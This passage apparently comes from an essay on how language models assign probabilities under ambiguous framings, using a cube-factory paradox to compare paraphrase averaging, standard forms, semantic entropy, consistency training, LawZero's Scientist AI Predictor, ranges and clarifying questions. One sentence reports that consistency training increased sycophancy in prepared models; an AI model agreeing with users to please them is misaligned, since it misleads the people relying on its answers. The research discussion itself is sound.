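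Even a plain average depends on where the paraphrases come from. When users reword questions but the developer's test data keep the original wording, Xin and colleagues' guarantee assumes that rewording a question doesn't change the distribution of paraphrases generated from it. But a program given a question about edges will probably produce other questions about edges, and a program given one about volumes will probably produce others about volumes, so the two averages would stay near 1/2 and 1/8.

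Nor can averaging remove the persistent conflicts that Potash found, because they appear in every wording.

### Standard forms and groups of meanings

Another method, which takes less work, is to convert every question into a standard form before the model sees it. If the standard form uses edge lengths in centimetres, all three of van Fraassen's questions become the edge question, and the model answers 1/2 each time. The conversion also removes accidental differences between answers to questions in centimetres and in millimetres. But a developer whose standard form used volumes would get 1/8 each time, so choosing the standard form amounts to choosing the parameter.

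We can also standardise the answers by grouping those that mean the same thing. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the best-known method, semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. A researcher samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The entropy of the groups then measures how uncertain the model is about the answer rather than its phrasing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a version in which a group's probability is its share of the samples.

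Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times and get "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. If we treat these as four different answers, the entropy is 1.28. Grouping them by meaning leaves two answers with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

A common test counts two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. This works for the Paris example but not for Keynes's book. "The book is crimson" implies "the book is red", but the reverse isn't true, so the two answers go into separate groups. If a model answers "red" three times, "crimson" twice and "blue" five times, the "red" group gets a probability of 0.3, even though half the answers imply that the book is red.

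Other versions group answers by a numerical measure of similarity, using a threshold that somebody has to choose. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a low threshold separates answers that differ slightly in meaning, and a high one merges them into broader concepts. Choosing the threshold is again a choice between a fine and a coarse partition. Automatic grouping also makes mistakes, though few on easy material. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports audits that found about 94 per cent accuracy on short factual answers.

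A system that groups the three cube questions by meaning can treat them as one question and enforce a single answer. But the answers "1/2" and "1/8" have different meanings, so grouping gives no reason to prefer either. Low semantic entropy gives no reason either, because it is zero for any model that always gives the same answer, even a wrong one.

We need outcomes to justify the probabilities we get from grouping answers by meaning. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence and compares it with how often that meaning is correct. Dixon compared the uncertainty in a model's choice of phrases with the known, exact uncertainty and found a correlation of about zero. The correlation rose to 0.74 after Dixon grouped the phrases and corrected the totals against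 known cases.

### Training and checking for coherence

The developer could also penalise incoherence directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on sets of related questions and reward consistent answers. For the cubes, the penalty could be the squared difference between the edge answer and the volume answer. This is zero whenever the two answers match, whether both are 1/2 or both are 1/8, and even if the model gives the same number to every question. Pres and colleagues therefore combine the consistency term with ordinary training on correct answers or rewards, "to prevent trivial solutions". They also mention experiments on specially prepared models in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users.

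The cube factory has no correct answer to train on, so the outcome depends on how training changes the existing answers. Suppose we make the answers 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 agree by replacing them with the single probability closest to all three. The result depends on how we measure closeness. Minimising the sum of the squared changes gives the average, 0.292. Minimising the largest change, as in Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence, gives 0.3125. One of the methods that Pres and colleagues list uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising the total divergence of the new answer from the old ones gives 0.266.

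The research organisation LawZero has a more ambitious plan, a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's training objective is zero only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a chosen prior and a fixed set of data. A posterior is coherent, so a Predictor that reached this target would give the same answer about the cube in all three wordings.

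The training data would also mark most text as something a particular source wrote, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the text is true. That should help with the problem Dragonevskiy described, in which a model correctly predicts what an author would write and its user mistakes the prediction for the model's opinion about the facts. So far, Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements and proofs that rest on stated assumptions, and they expect that no real Predictor will be perfectly consistent.

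The designers still have to supply the prior. Bengio and colleagues want a broad and neutral one, such as a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. Suppose there are only two such models of the factory, one that draws the edge uniformly and calculates the volume, and one that draws the volume uniformly and calculates the edge. With no data about the factory, equal weights give a short edge a probability of 0.31. In a language where the volume model takes one more bit to describe, the edge model gets twice its weight and the probability is 0.375. In a language where the edge model takes one more bit, the probability is 0.25. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong, and by "honest" they mean only that the Predictor reports the posterior faithfully.

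A developer can also use coherence as a check, without training for it. Potash designed the test of direct and rebuilt answers with Scientist AI in mind. In all seven models, the average error of the direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when they conflicted strongly with the rebuilt ones as when the two nearly agreed. A developer can therefore treat a strong conflict as a warning even when nobody knows the truth, but can't tell from it which answer to keep, since the rebuilt one was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

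Xu found a repair for Large Language Bayes, the method that gave one statistical model different weights in different coordinates. Xu also found that testing whether programs are equivalent by comparing data simulated from them could merge programs that differ. With realistic amounts of simulated data, the test could hardly distinguish a bell curve from a similar distribution with slightly heavier tails.

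Xu's repair instead generates the alternative forms itself. Templates rewrite a program in new coordinates, and a numerical check confirms at many points that the densities obey the change-of-variables rule. The method then approximates the marginal likelihood in each verified form and keeps the highest value. The approximations are never too high on average, so the highest should be the closest to the true value. For the centred eight-schools program, the approximation rose from −32.116 to −31.326, near the true value of −31.311. All eight simpler models that had wrongly ranked above the program then ranked below it.

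The repair works only for pairs of programs that the templates can connect, and Xu's templates cover one common family of models. It also doesn't determine whether to use a uniform prior on edge length or one on volume, which are different models. Without data, their weights depend only on how often the language model writes each one. If eight programs in ten used a uniform prior on edge length and the other two used one on volume, the probability of a short edge would be 0.425.

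### Giving a range or asking about the process

A model could give a range instead of one number, such as a probability between 1/8 and 1/2 for a short edge, depending on which quantity is uniform. This applies the imprecise view of credence to a model's output, and it has the same weakness, because the range depends on which priors we admit.

A range is more useful than a single number when both ends of the range lead to the same decision. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the edge is below 1 cm. At 10p the ticket is worth buying under every prior in the range, and at 60p under none, so we can decide without choosing a prior. At 30p the decision depends on the prior. The range makes this clear, whereas a single answer of 0.31 would make the ticket look like a slightly good buy.

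Using a range becomes a problem when we have to decide whether to trade at 30p. Suppose we own a ticket and somebody offers us 30p for it, today only. If we judge each option by its worst case, we should sell, because the ticket might be worth only 12.5p. If we use the midpoint of the range, the ticket is worth about 31p, so we should keep it. We therefore need a rule for acting on ranges, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of prior did.

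Xin and colleagues produce prediction sets, another alternative to a single number. Such a set lists enough possible answers to include the right one in, for example, 95 per cent of cases. For a question with only two answers, the set may have to contain both "below 1 cm" and "1 cm or more", which is certain to be correct but uninformative. The guarantee concerns the success rate over many questions like those used to set up the method, so it depends on a population, as a scoring rule does. Scientist AI could instead withhold its prediction altogether.

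Often the model's best response is to ask the user how the factory controls the size of its cubes. This applies Marinoff's reply to Bertrand, and it has the same limitation, since a user who knows nothing about how the factory works can't answer.

The model could then answer conditionally, giving 1/2 if an operator sets the edge length on a dial and 1/8 if the machine pours a measured volume of iron. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a related method by Hou and colleagues, Input Clarification, which generates several clarified versions of a question, has the model answer each, and pools the results. For the cubes, pooling would again need weights, and it would hide how the probability depends on the manufacturing process, which is the most useful part of the answer. Separate answers let the user apply what they know about the factory.

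We can estimate what a clarifying question is worth. Take the 30p ticket again, and suppose the factory uses either the dial or the measured pour. Let w be our credence in the dial. If we find out which one the factory uses, we buy the ticket only if it is the dial, where the expected profit is 20p, so our expected profit with the information is 20w pence. Without it, we can refuse the ticket and make nothing, or buy it and expect to make 37.5w − 17.5 pence. Asking helps most when those two options are equally good, at w = 0.47, where it is worth about 9p. If a phone call to the factory costs more than that, it isn't worth making for this ticket, whatever our credence. If the call is free, it is worth making unless we are already certain which one the factory uses.
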